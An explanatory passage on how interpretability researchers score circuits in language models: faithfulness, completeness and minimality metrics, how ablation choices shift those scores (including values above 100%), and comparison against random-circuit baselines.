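Researchers now calculate these scores in several ways. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures faithfulness by comparing the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to each possible next word. It tests completeness by removing the circuit and checking that accuracy on the task falls close to zero. It measures minimality as the share of the network's connections that the circuit contains.

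The scores also depend on how researchers disable the rest of the network. They can replace each part's activity with its average over many other inputs, or with its activity on one other input chosen at random. They can do this to whole units or to the connections between them. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) compared these choices on existing circuits, including the one for names. Random replacement gave lower faithfulness than averaging, and some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. A score can exceed 100% because the parts outside a circuit may reduce the model's preference for the right answer. If the whole model favours the right name by a margin of 3.0 and the circuit alone by 3.6, the circuit scores 120%. The paper warns that other choices might have led the discoverers of the name circuit to include different connections.

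One safeguard is to compare each circuit with random sets of connections of the same size, using the same calculation for both. Each of the 75 circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* did better than all 100 of its random sets. That is a fairly low bar, since a random set will usually break the path from input to output. A circuit can also be hard to read even if it contains only a small share of the connections, because one per cent of a million connections is still 10,000, and someone has to work out what they do.
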